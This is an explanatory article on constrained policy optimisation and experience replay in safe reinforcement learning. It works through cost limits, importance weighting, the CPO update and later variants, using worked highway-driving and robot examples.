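# Constrained policy optimisation with experience replay for safe reinforcement learning

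## The problem: maximising reward under a safety limit with little data

Constrained policy optimisation with experience replay is an approach to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separate measure of harm, called the cost, under a limit its designer sets. It learns from stored experience as well as from its latest trials, so it needs fewer trials. Engineers want both the limit on harm and the smaller number of trials for robots and self-driving cars, where a failed trial can injure someone. It is hard to keep to the limit while reusing stored experience, because that experience comes from earlier versions of the program, which behaved differently.

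### A car on a three-lane highway

A car can learn to drive on a three-lane highway in a simulator through reinforcement learning. The agent is the software that controls the car. At each time step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and then the state changes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) built such a task in *Towards Robust Decision-Making for Autonomous Highway Driving Based on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their state includes the car's speed and its angle to the road, the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle in each of eight directions, and the number of lanes to the left and right. An action is a target speed and a choice to move left, move right or keep the lane.

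The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and training changes it. In the running example, the reward grows with speed, from 0 at the minimum legal speed to 1 at the maximum. A second signal, the cost, is 10 for a collision and 1 for each step in which the gap to the vehicle ahead is too short.

The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which here means one drive. Most methods discount it by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

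### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced the method CPO, state the problem in this form, here with a single cost:

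maximise J(π) = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})] ≤ d

R is the reward, C is the cost and d is the cost limit. E is the average over all the drives the policy could produce, given the randomness in the traffic and in the policy's own choices. A policy is feasible if it meets the limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest J(π).

The meaning of the limit d depends on how costs are summed. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, whereas Achiam and colleagues discount future costs. Suppose the car follows too closely in one step out of 40, spread evenly over a drive of 1,000 steps. Its plain sum is 25, but its discounted sum at γ = 0.99 is about 2.5, so it would exceed a limit of 10 only under the plain sum. A single sum also combines different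 kinds of harm. With the costs above and no discounting, two short gaps in every drive and one collision in every five drives both average 2 per drive. A designer who cares about the difference needs a separate cost and limit for collisions, which the CMDP allows.

### Why a limit and not a penalty

The simpler approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward and train as usual. Farama's *Rewards*, a documentation page for a highway-driving simulator, describes such a reward: a coefficient a times the normalised speed, minus a coefficient b for a collision. The difficulty is choosing b. Suppose the car has only three driving styles, with the average return and cost per drive shown in the table, and the designer will accept an average cost of 2.

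| Driving style | Return | Cost | Return − 3 × cost | Return − 5 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang back | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Overtake with care | 66 | 2 | 60 | 56 |
| Tailgate | 100 | 10 | 70 | 50 |

With a penalty weight of 3, the car tailgates and incurs five times the acceptable cost. With a weight of 5, it hangs back and leaves the allowed cost unused. The car switches between the two at a weight of 4, and no weight makes careful overtaking the best choice. Setting the cost limit directly, at d = 2, rules out tailgating and makes careful overtaking the best choice.

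Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same for a small problem in one variable, where every penalty weight leads to one of two extremes and the constrained solution lies between them. They also point out that a weight sets how the objective is traded off against the constraint, not the level the constrained quantity will reach, so finding a usable weight takes repeated training. It took seven full training runs for a network that had to have at least half its parameters at zero. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from reinforcement learning. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another. Choosing at random between the permitted moves solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure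 that the agent learns to do so. The result is also a problem for methods that adjust the weight during training, since these can keep switching between extreme policies without settling on the right one.

Experiments also show this sensitivity to the penalty weight. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of vision-based safety tasks, tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 and obtained a wide range of trade-offs between reward and cost. A penalty can work well once its weight has been tuned. On two tasks, the penalised learner earned the highest reward of all the methods that kept within the limit.

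Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can tell before training whether a given penalty weight will produce the safety level they want. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too severe. Farama's page adds that if the rewards are negative, a car may do best by crashing early, because the crash ends the episode and stops the losses. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the alternative with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

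*ROSARL* (2023) disputes the separation of cost from reward, arguing that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward function and that designers should put the effort into a better reward. It is right about the difficulty. If the designer forgets to assign a cost to illegal lane changes, no limit on the other costs will prevent them. But the table shows a problem that remains even when the costs are specified perfectly. Ray and colleagues add that a cost may carry over between tasks where a reward does not, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the machine is doing. Designers can also combine the two approaches. Zhao and colleagues set a limit and also subtract the cost from the reward, so their car loses reward for a collision even when its average cost is within the limit.

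### What a limit on expected cost promises

J_C(π) is an average, so a policy can meet the limit of 2 even if some drives exceed it. Suppose the car in the table chooses its style at random before each drive, tailgating one time in five and otherwise hanging back. Its average cost is 2, so it is feasible. Its average return is 68, compared with 66 for careful overtaking, so it is the better solution to the CMDP. If every tailgating drive has a cost of exactly 10, then one drive in five has a cost five times the limit.

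Limiting the average cost gives some protection against high-cost drives. If costs are never negative and average at most d, Markov's inequality implies that at most one drive in five can have a cost of 5d or more, and at most one in a hundred can have a cost of 100d or more. If each collision adds 10 to a drive's cost, a limit of 2 therefore allows collisions in up to a fifth of drives.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares the expected-cost limit with stricter alternatives. A chance constraint bounds the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay under the limit with probability 1, and the strictest versions apply this requirement to the cost at each step. Expected cost remains popular largely because it has the same mathematical form as the return,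 so the same methods can estimate both.

A designer can enforce a chance constraint by setting a very small limit on expected cost. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of them. An undiscounted limit of 0.01 therefore keeps at least 99% of drives free of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its cost function on this idea and shows that, with discounting, the guarantee holds up to an error that shrinks as γ approaches 1. However, one drive with 30 unsafe steps counts as much toward the limit as 30 drives with one each, so the limit also excludes some policies that would satisfy the chance constraint.

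Vignola and colleagues note that many CMDP algorithms satisfy the safety limit only once training has converged. They require every policy the agent uses during training to satisfy it. Their proof that the method achieves this assumes enough prior knowledge to certify at least one safe policy before training starts. Even then, the guarantee covers only the expected cost of each policy, so an individual drive can still exceed the limit.

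### Value, advantage and their cost counterparts

To improve a policy, an algorithm has to know which actions helped. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under policy π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Suppose the car is behind a slow truck. Its current policy overtakes with probability 0.6 and stays behind with probability 0.4. The expected return is 50 for overtaking and 40 for staying, so the value of the state is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46. The advantage of overtaking is therefore +4 and that of staying is −6.

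The cost has the same three quantities, with C in place of R. Suppose the expected cost is 4 for overtaking and 0.5 for staying. The cost value is then 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.6, and the cost advantages are +1.4 for overtaking and −2.1 for staying. An algorithm that used only the reward would make overtaking more likely. But if every drive starts behind this truck and the limit is 2, the policy is already infeasible, and the update has to make overtaking less likely. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the values and advantages from data, usually with one network for the reward (a critic) and another for the cost (a cost critic).

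### Fresh data, old data and the distance between policies

Earlier in training, the car overtook the truck with a probability of only 0.2. Suppose it recorded 100 encounters under that policy, 20 of them overtakes. On-policy learning uses only data from the current policy, so it discards these encounters and the car has to record 100 new ones, of which about 60 will be overtakes. Off-policy learning can use both sets. The policy that produced a given piece of data is called its behaviour policy.

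A replay buffer is the store from which an off-policy method draws its training batches. Because the policy keeps changing, the buffer comes to hold data from many policies, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, and reusing that data reduces the interaction needed with the environment. With both sets in the buffer, the car has 200 encounters and 80 overtakes, a rate of 0.4 that matches neither policy's own rate. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that on-policy methods usually become biased when they use a replay buffer without special care.

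The standard correction is the importance weight, which is the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. In the old encounters, an overtake gets the weight 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 because the current policy overtakes three times as often, and a stay gets 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The calculation needs the old probabilities, so the generic replay scheme in *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (2021) stores the logarithm of each action's probability with the transition.

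It also helps to have one number for how far the policy has moved. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the actions of the first policy:

KL(π‖π_old) = Σ_a π(a|s) ln[π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)]

For the two policies behind the truck, this is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about 0.38. It is zero when the policies agree, and it is not symmetric, since swapping the policies gives about 0.33. A small change in the probability of overtaking, from 0.2 to 0.25, gives only about 0.007. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, notes that methods based on importance weights assume the two policies are not too different, and that small, conservative updates are one way to keep them close.

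### Fewer accidents in training, less certain costs

One reason to use replay in safety work is that learning in fewer steps can mean fewer accidents. A car that collides once in every 2,000 steps while it learns will have 500 collisions in a million steps. If replay lets it learn the same skill in 250,000 steps, it will have 125. This reduction depends on the collision rate staying the same, and a fourfold rise would cancel it.

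The truck example shows how the rate can rise. For simplicity, the example assumes that the cost following each choice does not depend on what the policy does later. The 100 old encounters have an average cost of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2, which is under the limit of 2. The mixed buffer of 200 averages 1.9, also under the limit, but the current policy's true expected cost is 2.6, which is over it. An algorithm that estimated cost directly from the buffer would allow the truck to drive faster.

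Importance weights repair this example exactly: (20 × 3 × 4 + 80 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 100 = 2.6. They work less well on a real road. If the old policy never overtook, the data contain no overtakes to reweight. A timid policy also spends little time in the middle of an overtake, with a fast vehicle closing from behind, and reweighting the decision to pass the truck does not add data about what happens next. The weights can also make the estimate very noisy when the old and new policies differ a lot. Old data from a more reckless policy would make the estimated cost too high and the car too cautious, but when training pushes a timid policy towards speed, the estimate is too low and the car can break the safety limit.

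According to Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, most safe reinforcement learning has stayed on-policy because off-policy methods, although they learn from fewer interactions, struggle to keep within cost limits both while collecting data and after deployment. They blame exploration that ignores cost and cost estimates that are too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) likewise identifies underestimated cost values as a key cause of violations during training. Old data are one source of such errors. Another is the policy's search for high reward and low cost, which favours actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate, whatever the age of the data.

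Fresh data do not entirely remove the difficulty. As Achiam and colleagues observe, an algorithm has to use drives made by the current policy to judge whether a proposed policy meets the limit, because the proposed policy has not driven yet. In on-policy learning the two policies are one update apart, while a replay buffer can hold drives made by policies from hundreds of updates earlier.

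## Constrained policy optimisation on fresh data

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) improves a policy in rounds. In each round, the car drives with its current policy π_k, and the algorithm computes one update from the recorded drives. CPO also uses these drives to predict how the next policy will perform. To keep this prediction reliable, it changes the policy only a little in each round, and Achiam and colleagues bound the prediction error.

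### Predicting the next policy's return and cost

The derivation starts from an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. It links the returns of any two policies π and π′:

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A^π(s, a)], with s drawn from ρ_π′ and a from π′

Here ρ_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s | π) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps discounted. The same identity holds for cost.

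We can apply the identity to the truck example. Every drive starts behind the truck, and passing it is the only decision, so the truck state has a share of 1 − γ, which cancels the factor in front. The current policy overtakes with probability 0.6 and has a return of 46 and a cost of 2.6. If a new policy overtakes with probability 0.5, its average advantage is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1, so its return is 46 − 1 = 45. Its average cost advantage is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × (−2.1) = −0.35, so its cost is 2.6 − 0.35 = 2.25.

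On a real road the identity has a practical flaw, because it averages over the states that the new policy visits. A car that overtakes more often spends more time in the fast lane, and the recorded drives contain too few of those moments. CPO therefore averages over ρ_π, the states that the current policy visited. The result is a surrogate, an approximation that the algorithm can compute from the data it has:

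L(π′) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A^π(s, a)], with s drawn from ρ_π and a from π′

The cost surrogate, L_C, uses the cost advantage instead. The actions must still be distributed as they would be under π′, so the algorithm multiplies each recorded advantage by the importance weight π′(a|s)/π(a|s). CPO therefore already uses importance weights, but its behaviour policy is only one update old.

The change of states introduces an error, and Achiam and colleagues bound it. They measure the distance between two policies in a state by the total variation D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. For overtaking probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 it is 0.1. They prove that the absolute differences between ρ_π′ and ρ_π add up to at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average D_TV. The factor is large because one different action can put the car in different states for the rest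 of the drive. The resulting bounds are:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L(π′) − 2γε/(1 − γ)² × E[D_TV]

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ L_C(π′) + 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² × E[D_TV]

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average advantage of π′, and ε_C is the same quantity for cost. Both averages of D_TV are taken over states from the current policy's drives.

### From a penalty to a trust region

An algorithm could maximise the lower bound on return while keeping the upper bound on cost under the limit d. If it started from a safe policy, its return would never fall and its cost would never exceed the limit. However, its steps would be tiny. At γ = 0.995, the value used in the CPO experiments, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² is about 80,000, so the penalty for almost any policy change is larger than the expected gain.

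CPO replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the size of the change. It measures the change by KL divergence, which bounds total variation through Pinsker's inequality, D_TV ≤ √(KL/2). The update becomes:

maximise E[A^{π_k}(s, a)]

subject to J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_C^{π_k}(s, a)] ≤ d

and average KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ

All the averages use states from the current policy's drives, and the actions in the two advantage terms come from the candidate policy π. The policies that meet the last condition form the trust region, and the current policy π_k is the reference policy at its centre. The idea comes from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a 2015 method without cost limits. C-TRPO, a later variant, changes the measure of distance so that the trust region contains only safe policies.

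### Solving for the step

A policy network has thousands of parameters, so even this problem is too hard to solve directly. For a small δ, straight lines approximate the reward and cost surrogates well. The KL divergence needs a quadratic approximation, because both its value and its slope are zero at the current policy. Write x for the change in the parameters, g for the gradient of the reward surrogate, b for the gradient of the cost surrogate and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The current violation is c = J_C(π_k) − d, which is negative when the policy is under the limit. The problem is then:

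maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Geometrically, the trust region is an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost constraint is a flat boundary with the safe side on one side of it. The solution has the form

x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νb)

where λ is a price on distance and ν, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price on cost. The algorithm finds both by solving the dual problem, which has two unknowns instead of thousands. With q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b, it maximises

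−(q − 2rν + sν²)/(2λ) + νc − λδ

over non-negative λ and ν. (The paper prints the last term as λδ/2, which fits a trust region defined without the factor ½.) If the cost constraint does not affect the best step, then ν = 0 and λ = √(q/2δ). If it does, then λ = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) and ν = (r + λc)/s.

Comparing c²/s with 2δ shows where the boundary lies. If c²/s is larger, the boundary misses the trust region. The region is then wholly safe when c is negative, and CPO takes the ordinary TRPO step. When c is positive the region is wholly unsafe, and CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward:

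x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b

If c²/s is smaller than 2δ, the boundary cuts the trust region and part of it is safe.

A two-parameter example illustrates the cases. Let H be the identity matrix, g = (3, 4), b = (1, 0) and δ = 0.02. The trust region is then a circle of radius √0.04 = 0.2, and only the first parameter affects cost. Without a cost constraint, the best step is (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2 and points in the direction of g. The table shows how the step changes with c.

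| Current violation c | Trust region | Step | Predicted change in the reward surrogate | Predicted violation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | wholly safe | (0.12, 0.16) | +1.00 | −0.18 |
| −0.05 | partly safe | (0.05, 0.194) | +0.92 | 0 |
| +0.10 | partly safe | (−0.10, 0.173) | +0.39 | 0 |
| +0.30 | wholly unsafe | (−0.20, 0) | −0.60 | +0.10 |

At c = −0.05, the first parameter can rise by only 0.05, and the rest of the step goes to the second parameter, which doesn't affect the cost. The multiplier is about 1.97, so raising the cost limit slightly would increase the reward by about 1.97 units per unit of added cost. At c = +0.10, the policy is already over the limit, but one step can correct the violation and still increase the reward. At c = +0.30, a safe step would need a length of at least 0.3, which is more than the trust region allows. The recovery step removes two thirds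 of the violation and leaves the rest for the next round.

The humanoid policy in the original experiments has about 9,000 parameters, so H would have about 81 million entries. CPO avoids inverting H by approximating H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with vectors.

The linear approximation can also be wrong at the end of the step, so CPO runs a backtracking line search, trying shorter steps in the same direction until one passes a check on the recorded data. The implementation of CPO (Achiam et al.) in OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning methods, accepts a step if the reward surrogate does not fall, the cost surrogate rises by no more than the unused allowance (zero for a policy over the limit), and the KL divergence is at most 1.5 times its target. The code skips the reward check for recovery steps.

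### How much the guarantee is worth

If CPO solved its trust-region problem exactly, the next policy would satisfy

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ)²

The bound holds for each update on its own, so violations do not add up from round to round. A smaller δ gives a stronger safety guarantee, and dividing δ by four halves the possible excess. But the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the settings of the original experiments, it allows an excess of up to about 5,600 times ε_C, or about 560 if ε_C is only 0.1. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost of a drive cannot exceed 200 under any policy, so in this example the bound does not rule out any policy.

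The practical algorithm does not meet the conditions of the proof either. Zhang, Vuong and Ross, in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list three sources of error in CPO: the sampled episodes, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. Sampling error can be large even with a big batch. In the humanoid experiment, each batch contained 50,000 steps, but an episode could last 1,000 steps, so the estimate of c could rest on as few as 50 episodes. The proof also assumes that the trust region contains a policy that satisfies the constraints, which is false in the recovery case.

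For these reasons, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin by constraining a larger cost, C⁺ = C + Δ, where a small network predicts Δ, the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The car then incurs a cost for approaching danger as well as for being in it. They also found that in the higher-dimensional tasks, estimating cost advantages from long stretches of a drive made the cost gradient much too large and led to unsafe steps. Giving less weight to distant steps corrected this.

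### The experiments of 2017

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks with simulated robots. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running fast around a large circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow safe strip. For the simplest robot, a point mass, the circle has a radius of 15 and the strip extends 2.5 to either side of the centre, so the best safe path runs back and forth along the strip. In Gather, the robot earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They trained the point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a humanoid on Circle only. The cost limits were 5 and 10 in Circle, and 0.1 and 0.2 in Gather.

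The main baseline was primal-dual optimisation, which used the same trust region but adjusted the penalty weight on cost, ν, gradually, raising it after each round over the limit and lowering it after each round under it. CPO computes ν from scratch in every round. Tests with TRPO, which ignored cost, confirmed that the best unconstrained behaviour broke the limits. The team ran five random seeds for the point mass and ten for the other robots, and reported the results as learning curves.

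CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in every task, and almost exactly at the limit in the two point-mass tasks. Primal-dual optimisation usually ended under the limit but exceeded it during training. In Ant-Circle its cost spiked around round 350, when the ant learned to run and the penalty on cost could not rise fast enough. Starting the penalty weight at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but removed much of its return. Fixed penalties did even worse in Ant-Circle. A weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the ant never learned to earn reward.

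In most of these comparisons the plotted cost was the enlarged C⁺, which is the quantity CPO constrained. In a separate test, CPO's true cost was slightly over the limit without the safety margin and almost exactly at the limit with it. The experiments support the claim that CPO keeps the average cost near its limit throughout training, at least on tasks of this kind. CPO also used a lot of data. For the ant, it collected 100,000 new steps for every update, so by round 350 it had collected 35 million steps and discarded nearly all of them.

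### Three simpler ways to take the step

Later researchers kept the surrogates and simplified the calculation. Three methods in this field share the acronym PCPO: Projection-Based, Proactive and Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization. The parallel method is for driving.

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update in two. The algorithm takes the TRPO step for reward alone, then moves to the nearest point that meets the linearised cost limit. In the example with c = −0.05, it goes to (0.12, 0.16) and then back to (0.05, 0.16). This gains 0.79 in predicted reward against CPO's 0.92, because the projection shortens the step and the method does not use the length this frees. With c = +0.3, it goes to (−0.3, 0.16), which removes the whole predicted violation in one round but leaves the trust region. The worst-case bound therefore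 grows with the current violation. On four control tasks, the method averaged 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods, though Zhang and colleagues note that it did not beat CPO consistently. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues describe it as needing no line search, but the version on the OmniSafe library's page for the method includes one.

First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), the method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids the matrix H. It first finds the best update among all possible policies, including those the network cannot represent. For the resulting policy, π*(a|s) is proportional to π_k(a|s) × exp[(A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a))/λ]. In the truck example, with λ = 10 and no penalty on cost, the probability of overtaking would rise from 0.6 to 0.80. With ν = 4, it would fall to 0.50. Ordinary gradient descent then fits the network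 to π*, skipping states where the policy has already moved too far. This method removes two of the three errors in CPO but leaves the sampling error. However, FOCOPS keeps λ fixed and adjusts ν gradually, so its penalty on cost can lag behind the policy, as in primal-dual optimisation. The worst-case bound also applies only to π*, not to the network fitted to it. On six walking robots with speed limits, FOCOPS kept approximately to the limits and achieved the highest return on five.

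CUP, from *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), combines the two ideas. Like projection-based CPO, it first improves reward and then projects back towards the safe set, but it uses gradient descent for both stages and needs no H. Its bounds also apply to generalised advantage estimation, the standard way of blending short and long stretches of a drive into one advantage estimate. Implementations already used such estimates, while CPO's theory assumed exact advantages. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise projection methods as often too cautious to be useful.

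### Newer methods: acting before, at and beyond the limit

A gradually adjusted Lagrange multiplier reacts to a violation only after it has happened. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) increase the penalty before the policy reaches the limit. They subtract a logarithmic barrier from the reward surrogate. The barrier's slope, which sets the weight on cost, is 1/(τ × slack), where τ is a constant and slack is the unused cost allowance. With τ = 10, the weight is 0.1 at a slack of 1, 1 at a slack of 0.1, and 10 at a slack of 0.01. Below that slack, the weight stays at τ, so the penalty remains defined when the policy crosses the limit. A small extra reward guides exploration near the boundary.

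They compared the method with others on four speed-limited robots, using six seeds. Each cell below gives the average return, then the average cost.

| Robot | Cost limit | CUP | FOCOPS | TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,077 / 234 | 1,152 / 255 | 1,307 / 260 | 1,342 / 240 |
| Walker2d | 333 | 2,650 / 293 | 3,084 / 386 | 2,786 / 296 | 3,573 / 313 |
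| Ant | 465 | 3,570 / 559 | 3,389 / 444 | 3,444 / 467 | 3,752 / 448 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 2,494 / 369 | 3,111 / 519 | 3,303 / 515 | 3,747 / 432 |

The proactive method had the highest return on all four robots and kept costs under every limit. Its costs also varied much less between runs. On HalfCheetah, the 95% confidence interval was ±16, compared with ±294 for TRPO with a multiplier. A fifth method, which applies a penalty only once the limit is exceeded, also respected all four limits but had a lower return. CPO was not in the comparison, so we can't tell from the table whether the barrier improves on it.

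Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization (FCPO), the method of Sun and colleagues, addresses the case where the trust region contains no safe policy. It moves the cost constraint into the objective as a penalty, σ × max(0, predicted violation), and keeps the trust region. A solution then always exists, so the algorithm needs no separate recovery rule. If σ is at least as large as the multiplier ν in the constrained problem, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solution. In the example with c = −0.05, any σ above 1.97 gives CPO's step. With c = +0.3 and σ = 10, the step is about (−0.17, 0.10). This step removes slightly less of the violation than CPO's recovery step but reduces the reward surrogate by 0.12 instead of 0.60. The practical version solves the problem approximately by gradient descent, adjusting the multipliers as it goes.

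Sun and colleagues trained FCPO for 10 million steps on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety tasks, with a cost limit of 25. In evaluation it had the highest reward on all eight and an average cost under the limit on six. On the other two, where a robot has to reach a goal among obstacles, its average costs were 29.8 and 31.4. CPO stayed under the limit on four tasks, a worse result than in the experiments that introduced it. One of its failures is doubtful because Sun and colleagues report identical figures for CPO and another method on that task. The largest gap in reward was on a swimming robot, where FCPO scored 147 and CPO 39. Individual episodes can also exceed the limit when the average does not. On one task, FCPO's cost averaged 13.7 with a standard deviation of 23.

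A policy can also waste reward by staying too far below the limit. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove for finite problems that if every reward-maximising policy breaks the limit, the best safe policy uses the whole cost allowance. Their update therefore has two parts. One follows the reward gradient with its component along the cost gradient removed, which keeps cost constant to a first approximation. The other moves the cost towards the limit from either side. A policy that has broken the limit can thus keep improving its reward while its cost returns to the limit. In the example, the reward part is (0, 4), and the boundary part is (0.05η, 0) at c = −0.05 and (−0.3η, 0) at c = +0.3, where η sets the strength of the boundary part.

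The theorem describes only the best policy, but the update applies its conclusion to every policy. If the reward gradient were (−3, 4), higher reward and lower cost would go together, and CPO would move away from the limit. The boundary-seeking update would discard the −3 and raise the cost for no gain, which is a serious drawback when the cost counts collisions. Holding a policy at the limit also leaves no margin for errors in the cost estimate. The convergence proof assumes exact gradients, and the experiment covers one navigation task. The method earned more reward on that task than two competing methods, which both settled well below the limit. CPO had already held its average cost near the limit in 2017, so the result is stronger evidence about those two methods than about on-policy methods in general.

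### Why these methods discard their data

These methods all begin each round by collecting new drives with the current policy. The algorithms of Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues and of Yang, Wang and colleagues both empty the data store at the end of each round. FOCOPS and FCPO pass over the same batch several times, but stop once the policy has moved too far from the one that collected it.

The surrogates need fresh data because each is an average over ρ_{π_k}, the states that the current policy visits. Importance weights correct the choice of actions but not how often each state appears in the data. With drives from older policies, the bounds on return and cost no longer apply without modification, because their error is measured over the current policy's states rather than those of a mixture of older policies.

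Errors in the violation c matter even more, because c decides which kind of step the algorithm takes. RECPO, which adds a replay buffer to this update, also has to estimate c. In the truck example, the mixed buffer gives an estimate of −0.1 when the true value is +0.6. With that estimate and the same gradients, the solver would treat an unsafe policy as safe and could make overtaking more likely.

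## Reusing old data in policy optimisation

Researchers worked out how to reuse old data in methods that have no safety limit, and constrained methods inherit their devices.

### Different actions and different states

An old policy chose different actions from the current one in the same state, which is the action mismatch. It also visited different states, which is the state mismatch. An importance weight on each action corrects only the action mismatch.

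In the truck example, the old policy overtook in 20 of 100 drives, and the current policy would overtake in 60. Suppose the cost of 4 for overtaking arises later, in the fast lane, where both policies drive identically. Every action in the fast lane then has a weight of 1. The weighted estimate of the fast-lane cost is 20 × 4 / 100 = 0.8 per drive, but the current policy's true cost is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The estimate is too low because the data contain too few visits to the fast lane, even though the weight for each action there is correct.

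To correct this, the algorithm has to multiply the fast-lane costs by the weight of the earlier decision to overtake, 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, which gives 2.4 again. In general, the correct weight for a state is the product of the weights of all the actions that led to it.

### Why weights over whole drives fail

The product of these ratios becomes useless over a long drive. If the ratio is 1.1 at every step, the product is 6.7 after 20 steps and 117 after 50. If the ratio is 0.9, the product is 0.12 after 20 steps and 0.005 after 50.

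Suppose the old and current policies are very similar. At every step, the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the current one chooses them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The ratios of current to old probability are then 1.1 and 0.9. The weight of a whole drive, which is the product of its ratios, still averages 1, so the estimate is unbiased. Its variance is 1.01^T − 1 for a drive of T steps, which is 0.22 for 20 steps and about 21,000 for 1,000 steps. A typical drive of 1,000 steps has a weight of about 0.007, and a few rare drives with enormous weights bring the average up to 1. By a common rule of thumb, about 21,000 such drives would provide as much information as one fresh drive.

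Wawrzyński capped the product in 2009, which bounds the variance but introduces bias. Łyskawa and Wawrzyński (2021) describe other remedies in *ACERAC*, a replay method for robots that act at very short intervals. An algorithm can add a correction term for what the cap removes, or keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data. It can also learn action values, Q(s, a), which need no weight for the action a because a is an input.

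### ACER: capped weights and an average policy

*Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (Wang, Bapst and colleagues, 2016) combined all of these remedies in a method called ACER. To keep variance much lower, ACER uses one weight per action and does not correct for the difference between the states the old policies visited and those the current policy would visit.

A single weight can still be very large, so ACER caps it at a constant c. It then adds back what the cap removed. Write μ for the behaviour policy, π for the current policy and w for the weight π/μ. For any quantity f that depends on the action,

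E_μ[w f] = E_μ[min(c, w) f] + E_π[max(0, (w − c)/w) f]

In the truck example, overtaking has a weight of 3 and staying has a weight of 0.5. With c = 2, the capped term for the return is 0.2 × 2 × 50 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 40 = 36, but the true return is 46. The correction term adds the missing 0.6 × (1/3) × 50 = 10. Its weight is always below 1, and the weight in the first term is capped at c, so neither weight can grow without limit. However, the correction term averages over actions that the current policy would take, and the stored drive may not contain them. ACER has to use its critic's estimate of f for these actions, so errors in that estimate also affect the correction.

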